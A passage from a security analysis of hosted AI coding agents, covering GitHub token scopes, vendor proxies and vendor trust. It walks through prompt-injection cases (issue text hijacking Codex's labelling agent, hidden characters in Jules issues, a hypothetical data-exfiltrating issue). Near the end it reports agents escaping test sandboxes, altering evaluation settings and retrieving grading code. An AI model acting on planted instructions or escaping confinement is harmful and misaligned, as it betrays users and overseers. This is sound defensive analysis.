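OpenAI develops Codex in a public GitHub repository where anyone can open an issue, and an automated job ran Codex on new issues to suggest labels. Worty and Madder (2026), of the security firm Depi, reported in November that text in an issue could take control of that agent. In *Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining*, they describe how they got out of the agent's sandbox, read secrets on the runner and tampered with a cache that the repository's build jobs used. This gave them control over what OpenAI would publish as its official Codex package on npm, which developers download millions of times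 a month. They published their account with OpenAI's permission, and describe a malicious release as something an attacker could have made, not something that happened.

Labelling an issue doesn't require permission to publish software. The attack got from the labelling job to the publishing job through the build system they shared, so using a new runner for each job didn't help much. The agent's sandbox was also on. If the same agent had run on an employee's laptop, the attackers would have reached that employee's files, but from the build system they could have reached everyone who installed the next update.

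Short-lived cloud identities can still give an attacker broad access. Pillar Security's *A WIF Of Fresh Access*, from August, describes how a malicious issue in the public repository of Google's Gemini CLI could also lead to commands running on the build machine. The job used Google's version of the OIDC arrangement, so the company did not have to store a permanent key. But the runner kept a cloud credential file in plain text, and the identity behind it had overly broad permissions. An attacker could have used the credential to take on other identities and gain Editor access, which allows changes to most things in a Google Cloud project.

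Google replied that the project was a dedicated sandbox used only for sorting Gemini CLI's issues, so the break-in would probably have done it little harm. Pillar Security answered that the excessive permission came from the setup Google supplied with its official action for running Gemini CLI in automated jobs. Other companies that followed the same instructions may have had the same weakness in projects that held something valuable.

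In both cases the agent ran far from any laptop and could still reach secrets, because automated jobs need credentials and people put them where the jobs run. The same will happen in Ruth's environment unless she adds secrets and network access one at a time and limits what each one allows. She can run the tests against a database of made-up invoices on the machine, keep a test-mode payment key behind the proxy, and use a cloud identity that can read only the folder of sample invoices. The only other credentials she needs are a tagged key for the tax-rate service and a download-only registry token. With this setup, the agent regains much less access than it lost in the move, as the third premise requires. With her live payment key, a broad cloud identity and an untagged network key, it could do more damage than an agent in her laptop's sandbox, where she would have had to approve each new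 host.

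## Repository access tokens

Even if Ruth adds no secrets, something has to copy her private invoicing repository to the hosted machine and later push a branch back to GitHub. GitHub allows this only with a credential, normally a repository access token, a string that lets anyone who has it read or change code. The fourth premise is that the developer can keep this access narrow.

A token can be narrowed by limiting which repositories it covers, which actions it allows there, how long it works and where it is stored. The first three limits determine what a thief could do with a stolen token, and the last determines how hard the token is to steal.

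### How a hosted agent gets into a private repository

Vendors usually get access to repositories through a GitHub App, which gives an outside service its own identity on GitHub. The vendor registers the app with a list of permissions, such as writing code or opening pull requests. The owner of a GitHub account or organisation then installs it on all repositories or only on selected ones. The owner has to accept every permission on the list to install the app.

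To use Claude Code's cloud sessions, Ruth first signs in to GitHub in her browser. According to Anthropic, a session can then clone any public repository, but it can work in a private one only if someone has installed the Claude GitHub App on that repository. If the repository belongs to an organisation, an owner may have to approve the installation.

The vendor's service requests a token when it needs to act, not when the owner installs the app. It signs a short request with the app's private key, and GitHub returns an installation access token that expires after one hour. The service can limit the token to certain repositories and some of the app's permissions; otherwise it covers everything the owner granted. The vendor can use the same private key to request tokens for every customer's installation, which makes the key one of the most valuable things it holds.

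The owner can therefore narrow the access when installing the app, and the vendor can narrow it each time it requests a token. Ruth's company controls only the installation, so it has to trust the vendor to request a token for only one repository when that is enough.

### Personal, user and installation tokens

GitHub also issues personal access tokens, which act for a person. The owner creates one by hand in GitHub's settings and pastes it wherever a program needs it. The older "classic" tokens work in every repository their owner can reach, within broad categories of action. A fine-grained token covers only the repositories and permissions its creator picks. In *Building Managed Agents That Use GitHub Without Exposing Your Token*, Schmid recommends a fine-grained token for an agent built on Google's Gemini, with read and write access to code, pull requests and issues in the repositories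 the agent needs.

GitHub gives a program a user access token when a user approves the program's request on a sign-in page. The token lets the program act in the user's name. If the program is a GitHub App, the token can do only what both the user and the app may do. GitHub's *Refreshing user access tokens* describes an eight-hour limit for these tokens, which the app's developer can choose whether to use. Where the limit applies, the program also gets a refresh token, which lasts six months and lets it obtain a new user token. The eight-hour limit therefore gives less protection than it seems to if both tokens are stored together.

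Older programs register with GitHub as OAuth apps instead. Their tokens normally don't expire, although GitHub revokes any that go unused for a year. Many developers use GitHub's command-line tool, `gh`, which gets this kind of token when they sign in through a browser.

| Token | Repositories | Actions | Lifetime | Usual location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classic personal access token | All that its owner can reach | Broad categories | Its owner decides | Settings files and shell variables on a laptop |
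| Fine-grained personal access token | Those its owner picks | Permissions its owner picks | Its owner decides | The same, or behind a proxy |
| `gh` sign-in token | All that its owner can reach | Broad categories | No end date; one year if unused | The laptop |
| GitHub App user token | Those that both the app and the person can reach | Those open to both | Eight hours, if the app uses expiry | The vendor's servers |
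| Installation token | Those in the installation, or fewer | The app's permissions, or fewer | One hour | The vendor's servers, sometimes the hosted machine |

### A theft at a company with 200 repositories

Suppose Ruth can read and change all 200 of her company's private GitHub repositories. At noon on a Friday, an attacker steals the credential her hosted agent uses, and nobody notices until nine on Monday morning, 69 hours later.

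If the credential is a broad user token, such as the one from `gh`, the attacker has the whole weekend to copy all 200 repositories and push changes to them. *Gheist* (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026), written for Wiz, describes a similar attack in the autumn of 2026. An automated tool used stolen GitHub tokens to plant a file in every repository each token could reach. The file made GitHub Actions print the repository's stored secrets, which the tool then collected. The researchers recovered more than 13,500 planted branches from more than 850 accounts, or about 16 per account, whereas one token at Ruth's company could have produced 200 branches.

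Since July 2026, GitHub has held suspicious Actions runs in public repositories until a collaborator approves them. Every public run from this campaign that McCarthy and Ramati checked was still on hold. But the hold doesn't cover private repositories, where the attack worked. In some large organisations, the attackers also copied private code, and someone used the organisation's cloud credentials hours later.

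An installation token that covers only the invoicing repository would stop working by one o'clock on Friday. Before then the attacker could copy the invoicing code in seconds and could also change it, but the other 199 repositories would be out of reach. The narrow scope limits the damage more than the short lifetime does. If the vendor had requested a token for all 200 repositories, the attacker would have had an average of 18 seconds for each, enough to copy many ordinary repositories even one at a time.

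A credential that works only through the vendor's proxy, and only for one branch, might be useless to the attacker because GitHub itself doesn't accept it. But if the proxy accepts requests from outside the hosted machine, the attacker could read the invoicing code and push to the agent's branch until the session ends.

| On Monday morning | Broad user token | Installation token for one repository | Proxy credential for one branch |
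|---|---|---|---|
| Private repositories the thief could have read | 200 | 1 | 0 or 1 |
| Where the thief could have pushed | Any unprotected branch in 200 repositories | Any unprotected branch in one repository | The agent's branch at most |
| How long the credential worked | 69 hours, and still working | An hour at most | Until the session ended at most |
| What the company has to check | 200 repositories and their secrets | One repository and its secrets | One branch |

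A thief who steals either token can get the invoicing code, and one who steals the proxy credential may be able to as well. Narrow access protects the rest of the company's code, but the safety of the repository the agent is working in still depends on the hosted machine's network limits and on nobody stealing the credential.

### Claude Code's Git proxy

Anthropic keeps the real GitHub token off the hosted machine and puts a proxy between the machine and GitHub. When Claude pushes a fix to the invoicing program, the steps are these:

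1. The Git program on the machine holds a scoped credential, a stand-in made for this purpose.
2. Git sends the new commits to the proxy with the stand-in.
3. The proxy verifies the stand-in and checks what the request would do.
4. If the request passes, the proxy swaps the stand-in for Ruth's real token and forwards the request to GitHub.
5. GitHub applies its own rules, as it would to any push made with that token.

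As with the proxies for other secrets, a hijacked agent can use this route but can't steal the real token. The check in the third step limits how the agent can use the route, and that check has become weaker. In October 2025, Anthropic described a proxy that allowed pushes only to the branch configured for the session, and its July 2026 documentation still limited pushes to the session's current branch. By December, Anthropic was describing a proxy that refuses to delete branches or push tags (labels that many projects use to mark releases) but "doesn't limit which branches a push can update". Anthropic tells customers to set that limit themselves with branch protection rules or rulesets on GitHub, which can, for example, refuse any change to the main branch that didn't come through a pull request.

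The change may make some work easier, such as updating several pull requests in one session, but it leaves customers responsible for a safeguard that Anthropic used to provide. If Ruth can push to the main branch and nobody has protected it, a hijacked agent could put code there directly, with no pull request for anyone to review. If the branch's protection rules exempt administrators and Ruth is one, the agent's pushes are probably exempt too, because they reach GitHub with her credential.

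The proxy also handles requests to GitHub's API, which Claude uses to read issues or comment on pull requests. Commands on the machine get a placeholder instead of the token. The proxy serves these requests only for repositories attached to the session. It rejects all requests to GraphQL, GitHub's more flexible second API. Anthropic doesn't give a reason, but a likely one is that the repository name is in the query instead of the web address, which makes GraphQL requests harder to filter.

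Ruth could undo much of this by storing her own GitHub token in the environment's variables. The token would enter the machine unchanged, as readable as any other variable, and anyone who took it could use it without going through the proxy. Adding the token also wouldn't fix common commands such as `gh pr`, which fail because the proxy blocks GraphQL requests whichever token they use.

### Two ways to connect the same product

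What the real token can do depends on how Ruth connected GitHub. If she signed in through the browser, sessions can work in a private repository only if somebody has installed the Claude GitHub App there. She could instead run `/web-setup` in the terminal, which reads the token that `gh` holds on her laptop and, once she confirms, sends it to Anthropic to be stored encrypted with her account. Sessions she starts can then work in any repository that token can reach, without the app.

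At the company with 200 repositories, `/web-setup` bypasses the owner's choice of where to install the app and gives access to everything Ruth can see. Anthropic keeps the command off by default for Team and Enterprise customers, which suggests that it recognizes this difference in access. Users who have already connected in the browser see a warning that the command will replace that connection.

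If Ruth disconnects GitHub in her Claude account, Anthropic deletes the credentials that her cloud sessions use, but the token stays valid until she revokes it on GitHub. If she got the token by signing in to `gh` through the browser, revoking it also signs `gh` out on her computers.

The proxy still answers API requests only for repositories attached to a session, so a broad token behind it is mostly a danger if someone breaks into the vendor's systems or Ruth's account. eSecurity Planet's *Malicious HEIF Upload Reached OpenAI’s Internal GitHub, Researchers Reveal* (2026) describes an account break-in that began with a malicious image file uploaded to the forum software Discourse. From there, researchers got through OpenAI's sign-in system to a connected Codex account, and then to one of OpenAI's internal repositories. Someone who controls a connected account can use its access to GitHub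 without seeing a token.

### Copilot's limits

Copilot cloud agent has the tightest documented limits of the four products. According to GitHub's *Application card*, the agent can access only the repository where it is creating a pull request. It can push to only one branch, either an existing pull request's branch or a new one whose name begins with `copilot/`. It therefore can't push directly to the main branch, even in a repository without protection rules. Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent* describes the agent's access to the repository as otherwise read-only.

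GitHub also holds workflows triggered by the agent's pull requests until someone with write access approves them. The agent receives only the Actions secrets a team has added to a separate `copilot` environment, not the repository's ordinary ones. These limits should block much of what the Gheist attackers did with broad tokens in private repositories. GitHub signs the agent's commits and names the person who started the task as co-author, so a team can later tell which changes came from Copilot. The commits planted in the Gheist campaign carried the token owner's name instead.

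Copilot also filters out hidden characters in issues and comments, which Rehberger had used to plant his instructions for Jules.

GitHub can offer these limits more easily than its competitors because it runs both the agent and the code host. Ruth doesn't have to give an outside company a token for her repositories. But the limits can't be stronger than GitHub's own security, which she already depends on.

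It is less clear how Google handles access for Jules. Jules clones the repository and returns a branch, so some credential has to allow both reading and writing. The damage from an attack like Rehberger's would depend heavily on whether a usable token was on the machine. The secondary account of the attack describes stolen credentials but doesn't specify whether they included a GitHub token. Ruth would be wise to assume that a token could be stolen and to connect only the repositories she needs.

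### The branch-name flaw in Codex

Codex used to have the real token on the hosted machine, at least briefly, because the container used it to clone the repository. According to SC Media's *OpenAI fixes Codex flaw that could lead to GitHub token theft*, the OAuth tokens expired quickly but carried broad permissions by default so that the agent could act for the user.

In December 2025, researchers at Phantom Labs, the research arm of the security firm BeyondTrust, reported to OpenAI that they could steal this token. Because of an ordinary programming mistake, Codex put the name of the chosen branch into a shell command without making sure the shell would treat it as plain text. Anyone able to create a branch could put commands in its name, and the container would run them during setup, while the token was readable.

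The attack required only that a user run Codex on that branch. The branch's name could look harmless in the Codex interface, and an attacker who controlled the repository could make the branch the default. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI Codex vulnerability enabled GitHub token theft via command injection, report finds* (2026) notes that one such branch could affect several users in a shared project. The researchers also obtained installation tokens from the containers that Codex started when someone mentioned it in a comment or pull request.

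The flaw also affected local users. Codex's terminal program and editor extensions store login details on the developer's computer, and the researchers found that an attacker could use those details to repeat the attack through OpenAI's servers.

Several of the usual protections would not have stopped the attack. Training the model to resist prompt injection wouldn't have helped, because the model wasn't involved. Codex's offline default didn't cover setup, when the commands ran. Even without a connection, SiliconANGLE reported, the token could appear in the task's output. The token was short-lived, but the researchers automated the attack and could take the token and use it before it expired, according to SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability in OpenAI Codex Allowed GitHub Token Compromise*.

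OpenAI rated the flaw critical. It made its first fixes within a week of the report and finished repairing the handling of branch names in January 2026. It also tightened controls on how containers expose tokens and reduced the tokens' scope and lifetime. BeyondTrust published its findings on 30 March, and two days later ThaiCERT's *Critical Vulnerability in OpenAI Codex Could Allow GitHub Token Theft* (2026) warned users in Thailand. The published accounts describe a demonstration, not thefts from real customers.

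BeyondTrust advises users to check what permissions their coding agents have on GitHub, watch shared repositories for odd branch names, and replace their tokens regularly. This is sensible, but customers could not have found or fixed the flaw themselves, and these steps mainly limit the damage from any future flaw.

A proxy like Claude Code's would have reduced the loss much more. The commands in the branch name would still have run and could have read the code on the machine, but they would have found only the stand-in credential. The reported fixes limit what Codex's tokens can access and make them harder to expose, but don't keep them off the machine. The research predates the rebuilt Codex cloud of September 2026, so it doesn't establish where the token is kept now.

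### What a narrow token cannot prevent

An agent with permission to push to one branch could push malicious code to it, and code review is the only remaining check. Even permission to comment can be harmful, because some companies use tools such as Atlantis, which can change the company's cloud servers when somebody writes a particular comment on a pull request. The replies that Claude posts under Ruth's name during auto-fix might set off such a tool, so Anthropic advises customers to consider turning auto-fix off in repositories where a comment can deploy infrastructure.

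Claude Code lets a user attach more than one repository to a session, which creates a different kind of problem. Ruth might attach the private invoicing repository and a small public library it uses so Claude can fix a bug affecting both. If a stranger has planted instructions in one of the library's issues, Claude could read them and copy parts of the invoicing code into a branch of the public library.

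Every step in the library example uses access that Ruth granted. The network allowlist doesn't cover the GitHub proxy, so it wouldn't stop the attack. McCarthy and Ramati point out that Gheist had the same advantage because it sent secrets out through GitHub's own API, so defenders had no outside address to block. The library example is hypothetical, but it is a good reason not to attach a private repository to a session that also reads text from strangers. Copilot limits each task to one repository, so the second repository wouldn't be there.

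The limits also fail if people find them annoying and choose wider ones. When a private repository is missing from Claude Code's list, someone has to add it to the app's installation, which in an organisation may mean asking an owner. After a few such requests, an owner may well install the app on all repositories. That choice also covers repositories the company creates later, including ones nobody would want an agent to see. From then on, each token's scope depends on what the vendor requests.

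So the fourth premise is partly outside the developer's control. Ruth and her company can choose the repositories and restrict some actions with branch rules. The vendor decides how long its tokens last and whether they ever enter the hosted machine, and it can change those decisions, as Anthropic did with its branch check. If the app is installed on only one repository and the main branch is protected, a theft would be a small incident in most companies. A user who ran `/web-setup` on a broad `gh` login gets the same convenience but could lose much more.

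### The tokens already on the laptop

The fair comparison is with the credentials Ruth already has. Her `gh` token reaches all 200 repositories and has no expiry date, and an SSH key registered with GitHub gives similar access to the code until she removes it. The malicious Nx packages collected tokens like hers. McCarthy and Ramati traced some of the tokens used in Gheist to infostealers (malware that collects saved logins from computers) and to earlier attacks on software suppliers.

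None of those traced sources was a hosted coding agent, and researchers found the Codex flaw. This is some evidence that repository credentials are safer with the vendors than on laptops, but it isn't strong. Hosted agents are new, and far more developers keep tokens on their own machines, so thieves have had more to find there.

After moving the agent, Ruth also still needs the token on her laptop to pull the agent's branch and do her own work. The GitHub App gives the vendor a second, narrower form of access, while `/web-setup` copies the same broad token to a second place. The move does keep the laptop's token away from a hijacked agent.

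She can get a good part of that protection while still running the agent locally. A fine-grained token for the invoicing repository that expires in a month would give a local agent about as little access as a well-configured cloud session has. A proxy can restrict the agent further, and such proxies aren't limited to hosted coding agents. NVIDIA's documentation for its OpenShell sandbox includes an example in which Claude Code tries to change a file through GitHub's API. The sandbox's proxy allows reads from the API but blocks the write and logs the refusal. Schmid's arrangement for Gemini agents likewise keeps the real token outside the sandbox. The developer has to create the token or write the rules in these cases, while Claude Code's cloud sessions come with the proxy already in place.

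## Trust in the vendor

The vendor's servers hold the private key of its GitHub App, the stored sign-ins and the proxies that keep tokens away from the agent. Ruth can't inspect any of these. The fifth premise is that the vendor protects them, and the machines it hosts, at least as well as developers protect their laptops. Ruth already trusted the vendor to some extent before the move, because she was sending it code when she ran its agent on her Mac.

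### What the customer relies on

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *PLANTWIN* that a local sandbox doesn't stop the cloud model from seeing the code. Running Claude Code on a laptop is therefore also unsuitable for a developer who doesn't want Anthropic to see any of her code.

| What the customer relies on | Local agent with a cloud model | What a hosted machine adds |
|---|---|---|
| Separation between customers | Already, for conversations | Separation between machines that hold whole repositories |
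| Control plane | Already, for sign-in and for passing on the model's commands | The power to start machines that can reach the code while the developer is away |
| Stored account connections | Only for connectors the developer has added | Access to GitHub, needed for almost any private repository |
| Limits on what staff can see | Already, for text the model has read | The same limits for everything on the machine's disk |
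| Retention | Already, for prompts and replies | Disk copies and saved task files |
| The vendor's own suppliers | Already, for accounts, billing and model servers | Whichever company supplies the machines, such as Amazon for Cursor |

The control plane deserves more attention than it usually gets, because someone who takes over Ruth's account can start tasks that use anything connected to it. The researchers who got from a forum upload to one of OpenAI's internal repositories did so through a connected Codex account. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (Soldani, 2026) similarly warns that Claude Code's scheduled routines run with every credential connected to the account.

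In one respect, developers rely on the vendor more when the agent is local, because the vendor writes and updates a program that runs on the laptop with the developer's own access. If an attacker had used the flaw that Worty and Madder found to publish a malicious Codex release, the release would have reached everything on the laptops that installed it. On a hosted machine, it would have reached one project and whatever the user had added to it.

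Yu and colleagues propose a way to reduce the older kind of trust. Software on the developer's side turns the project into an abstract map with names and contents removed, the cloud model plans from the map, and the local software carries out the plan on the real files. On 60 tasks with four cloud models, none of the sensitive items reached the model, and the full system lost less than 2.2% in usefulness. But these were planning tasks, and an agent rewriting Ruth's invoicing code will probably need to read it. The method also requires the raw files to stay local, so it can't help on a vendor's machine.

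### What vendors keep

As of September 2026, Cursor says that in its Privacy Mode it never trains on customers' code and keeps the code only to run the agent. With Privacy Mode off, it collects prompts and development environments to improve its product. Each run keeps the setting it started with, so turning Privacy Mode on during a run affects only later runs.

Cursor stores each hosted agent's conversation indefinitely by default. It also keeps encrypted copies of the machine's disk for 90 days, and the 90 days restart whenever an agent starts from a copy. Customers can delete a conversation but can't delete a disk copy on demand. If a customer tried Cursor for one task on 1 September and deleted the conversation the next day, a copy of the disk, normally including their code, could remain until about 30 November. Some Enterprise customers can limit conversation storage to 90 days, but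 this doesn't make the disk copies expire sooner.

Anthropic keeps cloud sessions until the user deletes them, but keeps disk snapshots for only about a week. OpenAI and Anthropic have applied different terms for model training to personal and business accounts, so a developer who works on company code through a personal subscription may be accepting terms that the company never agreed to.

A vendor that keeps no data may not notice that a thief is using Ruth's account. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (1 September 2026) explains that some misuse of its models involves credentials stolen from business customers, which is hard to detect without monitoring traffic. Anthropic planned to store the monitoring data in cloud infrastructure that the customer controls, introducing this in phases from the autumn, with Claude Code among the supported products.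 Until then, it planned to give eligible customers zero retention on its Fable 5 and 5.1 models.

A vendor's staff may also be able to read the data it keeps. Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, describes two cases in which Anthropic reported threatening conversations to the police within six weeks, and criticises the company for publishing no threshold for such reports. Both cases involved chats rather than coding sessions, and few people would object to reporting a threat of violence, but they show that people can end up reading a conversation with Claude.

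Any of these terms may change before a company signs a contract. Soldani counted 203 pages in Anthropic's Claude Code documentation on 12 November 2026, with 41 added and 29 removed since 23 August.

### One vendor or a thousand laptops

A vendor holds authorisations for many customers, so one break-in could expose them all. A small model with entirely invented numbers helps to compare this risk with the risk on laptops.

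Suppose 1,000 developers each face a 2% chance a year that somebody compromises their laptop and takes over their code-hosting account. The expected loss is 20 accounts a year, and if the compromises are independent, the number will nearly always fall between 10 and 30. Now suppose one vendor holds all 1,000 authorisations and has a 0.5% chance a year of losing every one. The expected loss is only 5 accounts a year, but the vendor would lose none in most years and all 1,000 once every 200 years on average.

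On these numbers an individual developer should prefer the vendor, because her own risk falls from 2% to 0.5% and it matters little to her whether the other 999 developers lose their accounts on the same day. A simultaneous loss matters much more to people who use software written by many of the 1,000, since an attacker with every authorisation could plant code in all those projects at once.

A company may already have the concentration problem on its laptops. If ten developers at Ruth's company can each read all 200 repositories, one compromised laptop exposes them all. If each laptop has a 2% chance of being compromised in a year, the chance that at least one will be is about 18%.

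Laptop losses are correlated too. The malicious Nx packages exposed more than 1,700 users in the four or five hours they were available, and a flaw in a common tool could also expose many users quickly. The third row of the table accounts for this by adding a 1% chance that a poisoned package compromises 300 developers at once, and it lowers the risk of separate compromises to keep the average at 20. The laptops then have a bad year too, but it is about a third as bad as the vendor's.

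| Case (all numbers invented) | Expected accounts lost a year | Ordinary year | Bad year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptops, 2% each, independent | 20 | About 20 | About 30 |
| One vendor, 0.5% chance of losing all | 5 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Laptops, 1.7% each, plus a 1% chance of losing 300 at once | 20 | About 17 | About 310 |
| The same vendor, with the laptops still in use at 1% each | 15 | About 10 | 1,000 |

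The last row corrects a more serious mistake in the simple comparison, which ignores that developers who move their agents to a vendor still have laptops. The move removes only the laptop risk that the agent causes. If agents cause half of all laptop compromises, 10 of the 20 expected account losses remain and the vendor adds 5, so the total falls to 15. If they cause a tenth, 18 remain and the vendor adds 5, so the total rises to 23. With these numbers, the move reduces losses only if agents cause more than a quarter of laptop compromises.

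The fifth premise is therefore too weak. A vendor could be safer than the average laptop and still make things worse overall, because moving agents there reduces total risk only if the vendor adds less risk than the agent contributes to the laptop's. Nobody seems to have measured the agent's share. It may still be small for most developers, judging by where the Gheist attackers got their tokens, but it should be much larger for someone who runs agents all day with the sandbox off.

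The count favours the laptops because it treats all losses as equal, even though a compromised laptop exposes much more than one repository. But the 0.5% shouldn't be treated as fixed, because a vendor with access to thousands of companies attracts attackers who would never bother with one developer's laptop.

### Authorisations stolen in 2022

A vendor that holds credentials for its customers' accounts can expose their code if those credentials are stolen. This happened in April 2022 to customers of Heroku, which hosts web applications, and Travis CI, which runs projects' tests. They had connected their GitHub accounts to these services, which held OAuth user tokens for them. GitHub's *Security alert* (2022) describes how an attacker used stolen tokens to download private repositories from dozens of organisations.

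GitHub itself was one of the victims. On 12 April it noticed that someone had used an Amazon cloud key to enter the production systems of npm, which it owns. It believes the attacker found the key in npm's private repositories after downloading them with one of the stolen tokens. Read access to code can therefore lead to access to other systems when the code contains keys.

For most people who had connected the affected apps, the attacker only listed the organisations they belonged to, then picked targets and copied some of the targets' private repositories. The assumption in the model that a vendor loses every account at once therefore overstates the damage, though everyone who had connected an app still had to find out whether they were affected. On 27 April, GitHub was sending them its last expected notices. It had finished notifying the affected npm users by 2 June, according to its *npm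 security update* (2022).

Heroku learned of the theft from GitHub, which shows that a vendor's monitoring can miss the theft of what its customers most need it to protect. In a statement quoted in The Stack's *GitHub hacked, npm data downloaded in an evolving supply chain attack*, Heroku said that the attacker had downloaded some of its private repositories on 9 April and that GitHub told Heroku's parent company, Salesforce, on 13 April.

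Neither company sold a coding agent, but Travis CI was similar in design because it ran customers' code on hosted machines and held authorisations for their repositories. The stolen tokens were the same kind as the `gh` token a developer can send to Anthropic with `/web-setup`, not the short-lived installation tokens that a GitHub App uses.

### The CodeRabbit key

CodeRabbit is an AI service that reviews pull requests, and its GitHub App has permission to write to customers' code. In January 2025, researchers at Kudelski Security told the company that they had run their own code on its production servers. This was possible because CodeRabbit ran RuboCop, one of its code-checking tools, outside the sandbox it used for the others, and a project under review could make RuboCop run code.

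The environment variables on CodeRabbit's server contained the private key of its GitHub App, the database password and API keys for several AI companies. With the app's key, an attacker could have requested a new token whenever the old one expired, so the tokens' short life would have given no protection. In *How We Exploited CodeRabbit*, Amiet (2025) counted more than 80,000 installations of the app and wrote that a million repositories were exposed. The million is CodeRabbit's own marketing figure and probably includes projects hosted outside GitHub, so the key probably gave access to somewhat fewer.

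CodeRabbit's *Our response to the January 2025 Kudelski Security vulnerability disclosure* (2025) reports that the company disabled the tool within an hour, replaced the exposed secrets within three hours and had a full fix running within twelve. The company found no evidence that anyone else had used the flaw or that anyone had accessed customer data. The response was fast, but both accounts appeared on 19 August, almost seven months later.

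CodeRabbit's flaw is the closest precedent outside the hosted coding agents, because the company ran tools on strangers' code, on its own servers, with a key that gave access to its customers' repositories. Codex's branch-name flaw is closer still, but it exposed individual users' tokens, whereas CodeRabbit's exposed the key used to generate every customer's tokens. According to CodeRabbit's *Our security posture*, a sandbox now holds only a short-lived token for the repository under review and can't reach the internal network.

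Qodo, another AI code reviewer, had the same problem as CodeRabbit. *How We Exploited Qodo* (Amiet, 2026) describes how the researchers also ran code on Qodo's production server and obtained an Amazon cloud key with administrator permissions. An attacker could have gained write access to customers' repositories. Qodo confirmed the flaw, fixed it and said it had found no sign that anyone had exploited it or taken customer data.

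### Anthropic's business systems and suppliers

In October 2026 the security startup Cathedral got into some of Anthropic's sales, personnel and IT systems while taking part in Anthropic's programme for outside researchers. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that Cathedral's AI agents entered through flaws in third-party business software and reached pay details, meeting transcripts and Slack messages. Anthropic says the agents did not reach source code, model weights or customers' conversations, and nobody has reported that they reached customers' hosted machines.

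Anthropic also says that Cathedral first spent several days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026). If that is right, the intrusion is worrying about the systems Anthropic buys, though the failed attempts are mildly reassuring about those it builds. The two companies disagree about how serious the intrusion was, and both have an interest in the answer, Cathedral because it sells security tools.

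*앤트로픽서 국내 기업 계정 100여 건 유출* (서 and 최, 2026) reports that an intrusion affected about 100 Korean business accounts, exposing names, email addresses, account identifiers, plan levels, and usage and spending figures. The intrusion took place on 8 October, and Anthropic noticed it and cut off access on 10 October. It notified business customers four weeks later, on 7 November, twelve days after the first press reports. An attacker could use this kind of data to write a convincing fake email to the person who manages a company's Claude account.

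Alex Stamos, the security chief at Cognition, which makes the hosted coding agent Devin, thinks Anthropic could have handled its suppliers better. But he calls the risk from connected third-party applications a huge problem for everyone, according to Europa Press' *Agentes de IA de una 'startup' acceden a Anthropic* (2026).

A vendor's suppliers can also leak information that helps with a later break-in. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* describes a group that reached a restricted Anthropic model by guessing its online location. The group knew Anthropic's naming habits from a breach at Mercor, a company that recruits people for AI feedback work. The attackers in that breach got in through LiteLLM, an open-source tool. An Anthropic customer would have had no reason to know that LiteLLM mattered.

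### Agents that left their test machines

Two incidents from 2026 give more direct evidence on whether AI companies can confine agents to the machines they supply. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. *AI #195* (November 2026), by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes OpenAI's account of the second, in which five agents built on other agents' work on 19 July to run commands on the company's own research computers. They changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code.

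Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reported three cases in which a Claude model reached the internet during a test and then got into another organisation's real systems, although the prompts stated that the models had no internet access. Law firm Lowenstein Sandler's commentary, *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*, explains that a configuration mistake had left the machines connected, and that neither Anthropic nor its testing partner knew until extra monitoring found it.

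Both incidents show that a vendor can believe an environment is isolated when it isn't, and a customer is much less likely than the vendor to notice. The OpenAI case is more troubling for customers because the agents crossed from their assigned machines into the vendor's own computers. Neither incident is a reported breach of customers' hosted machines, though. The tests asked models to attack things, which Ruth's invoicing task doesn't, and Anthropic says its tests ran on infrastructure separate from its internal systems and customer data.

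### What a vendor can do better

The best argument for vendors is that they can fix a flaw for every customer at once. CodeRabbit did this by moving one tool into its sandbox, and Qodo told its users that they didn't need to do anything. A flaw in a program on 1,000 laptops remains on some of them until the last developer updates.

Vendors also revoke exposed credentials faster. CodeRabbit replaced its exposed credentials within three hours, while most of the GitHub tokens leaked in the Nx attack still worked more than a day later. Each Nx victim had to notice the theft and know which tokens to cancel.

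Unlike Ruth, vendors also employ people to watch for intrusions. Anthropic says its monitoring flagged some of Cathedral's activity before Cathedral reported it. Few developers would notice within two days that someone had read the files on their laptop. According to Soldani, companies can also keep their own logs by exporting Claude Code's permission decisions, connector connections and sign-ins, with an identifier that ties each event to the prompt that caused it.

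These advantages depend on the vendor finding the problem and disclosing it. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* reports that the three companies rewarded researchers for flaws in their agents without publishing advisories, and notes that the industry has no established way to disclose such flaws. A customer may never learn that a flaw existed, or that it was open during one of their tasks.

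The premise is probably true for an ordinary developer with an unhardened laptop and a large, well-staffed vendor. It is much less certain for a small vendor, or for a company that already manages its laptops carefully.

### What an outside audit covers

Vendors often cite a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm examines a company's controls against criteria set by the American Institute of CPAs. Every SOC 2 report covers security, and the company chooses whether to add availability, confidentiality, processing integrity or privacy. A Type 1 report assesses the design of the controls on one date. A Type 2 report also tests whether they worked over a period, usually several months to a year.

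A SOC 2 report is decent evidence that a vendor removes former employees' accounts, reviews changes and has a plan for incidents, but it doesn't certify that the software has no flaws. The vendor defines which system the auditors examine, so a new hosted product may fall outside it, and the report can exclude suppliers' controls. Auditors also test samples, so they could confirm that a company requires sandboxes and still miss the one tool that runs without one. CodeRabbit's response to its flaw lists SOC 2 Type 2 among the standards it will continue to meet, but outside researchers found the flaw.

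Penetration tests and bug bounties look for actual flaws, but only within an agreed scope. An earlier version of Anthropic's disclosure policy, since replaced, excluded systems run by its suppliers, even those under an Anthropic web address. Cathedral later got in through suppliers' software.

In a post about a breach at the hosting company Vercel, CodeRabbit suggests questions that are more useful to Ruth, such as whether customers share a sandbox, whether tokens cover one repository or many, whether employees can read stored code, and whether the vendor will show its latest security assessment under a confidentiality agreement. Ruth's company should ask for the answers in writing, because it can't check most of them.

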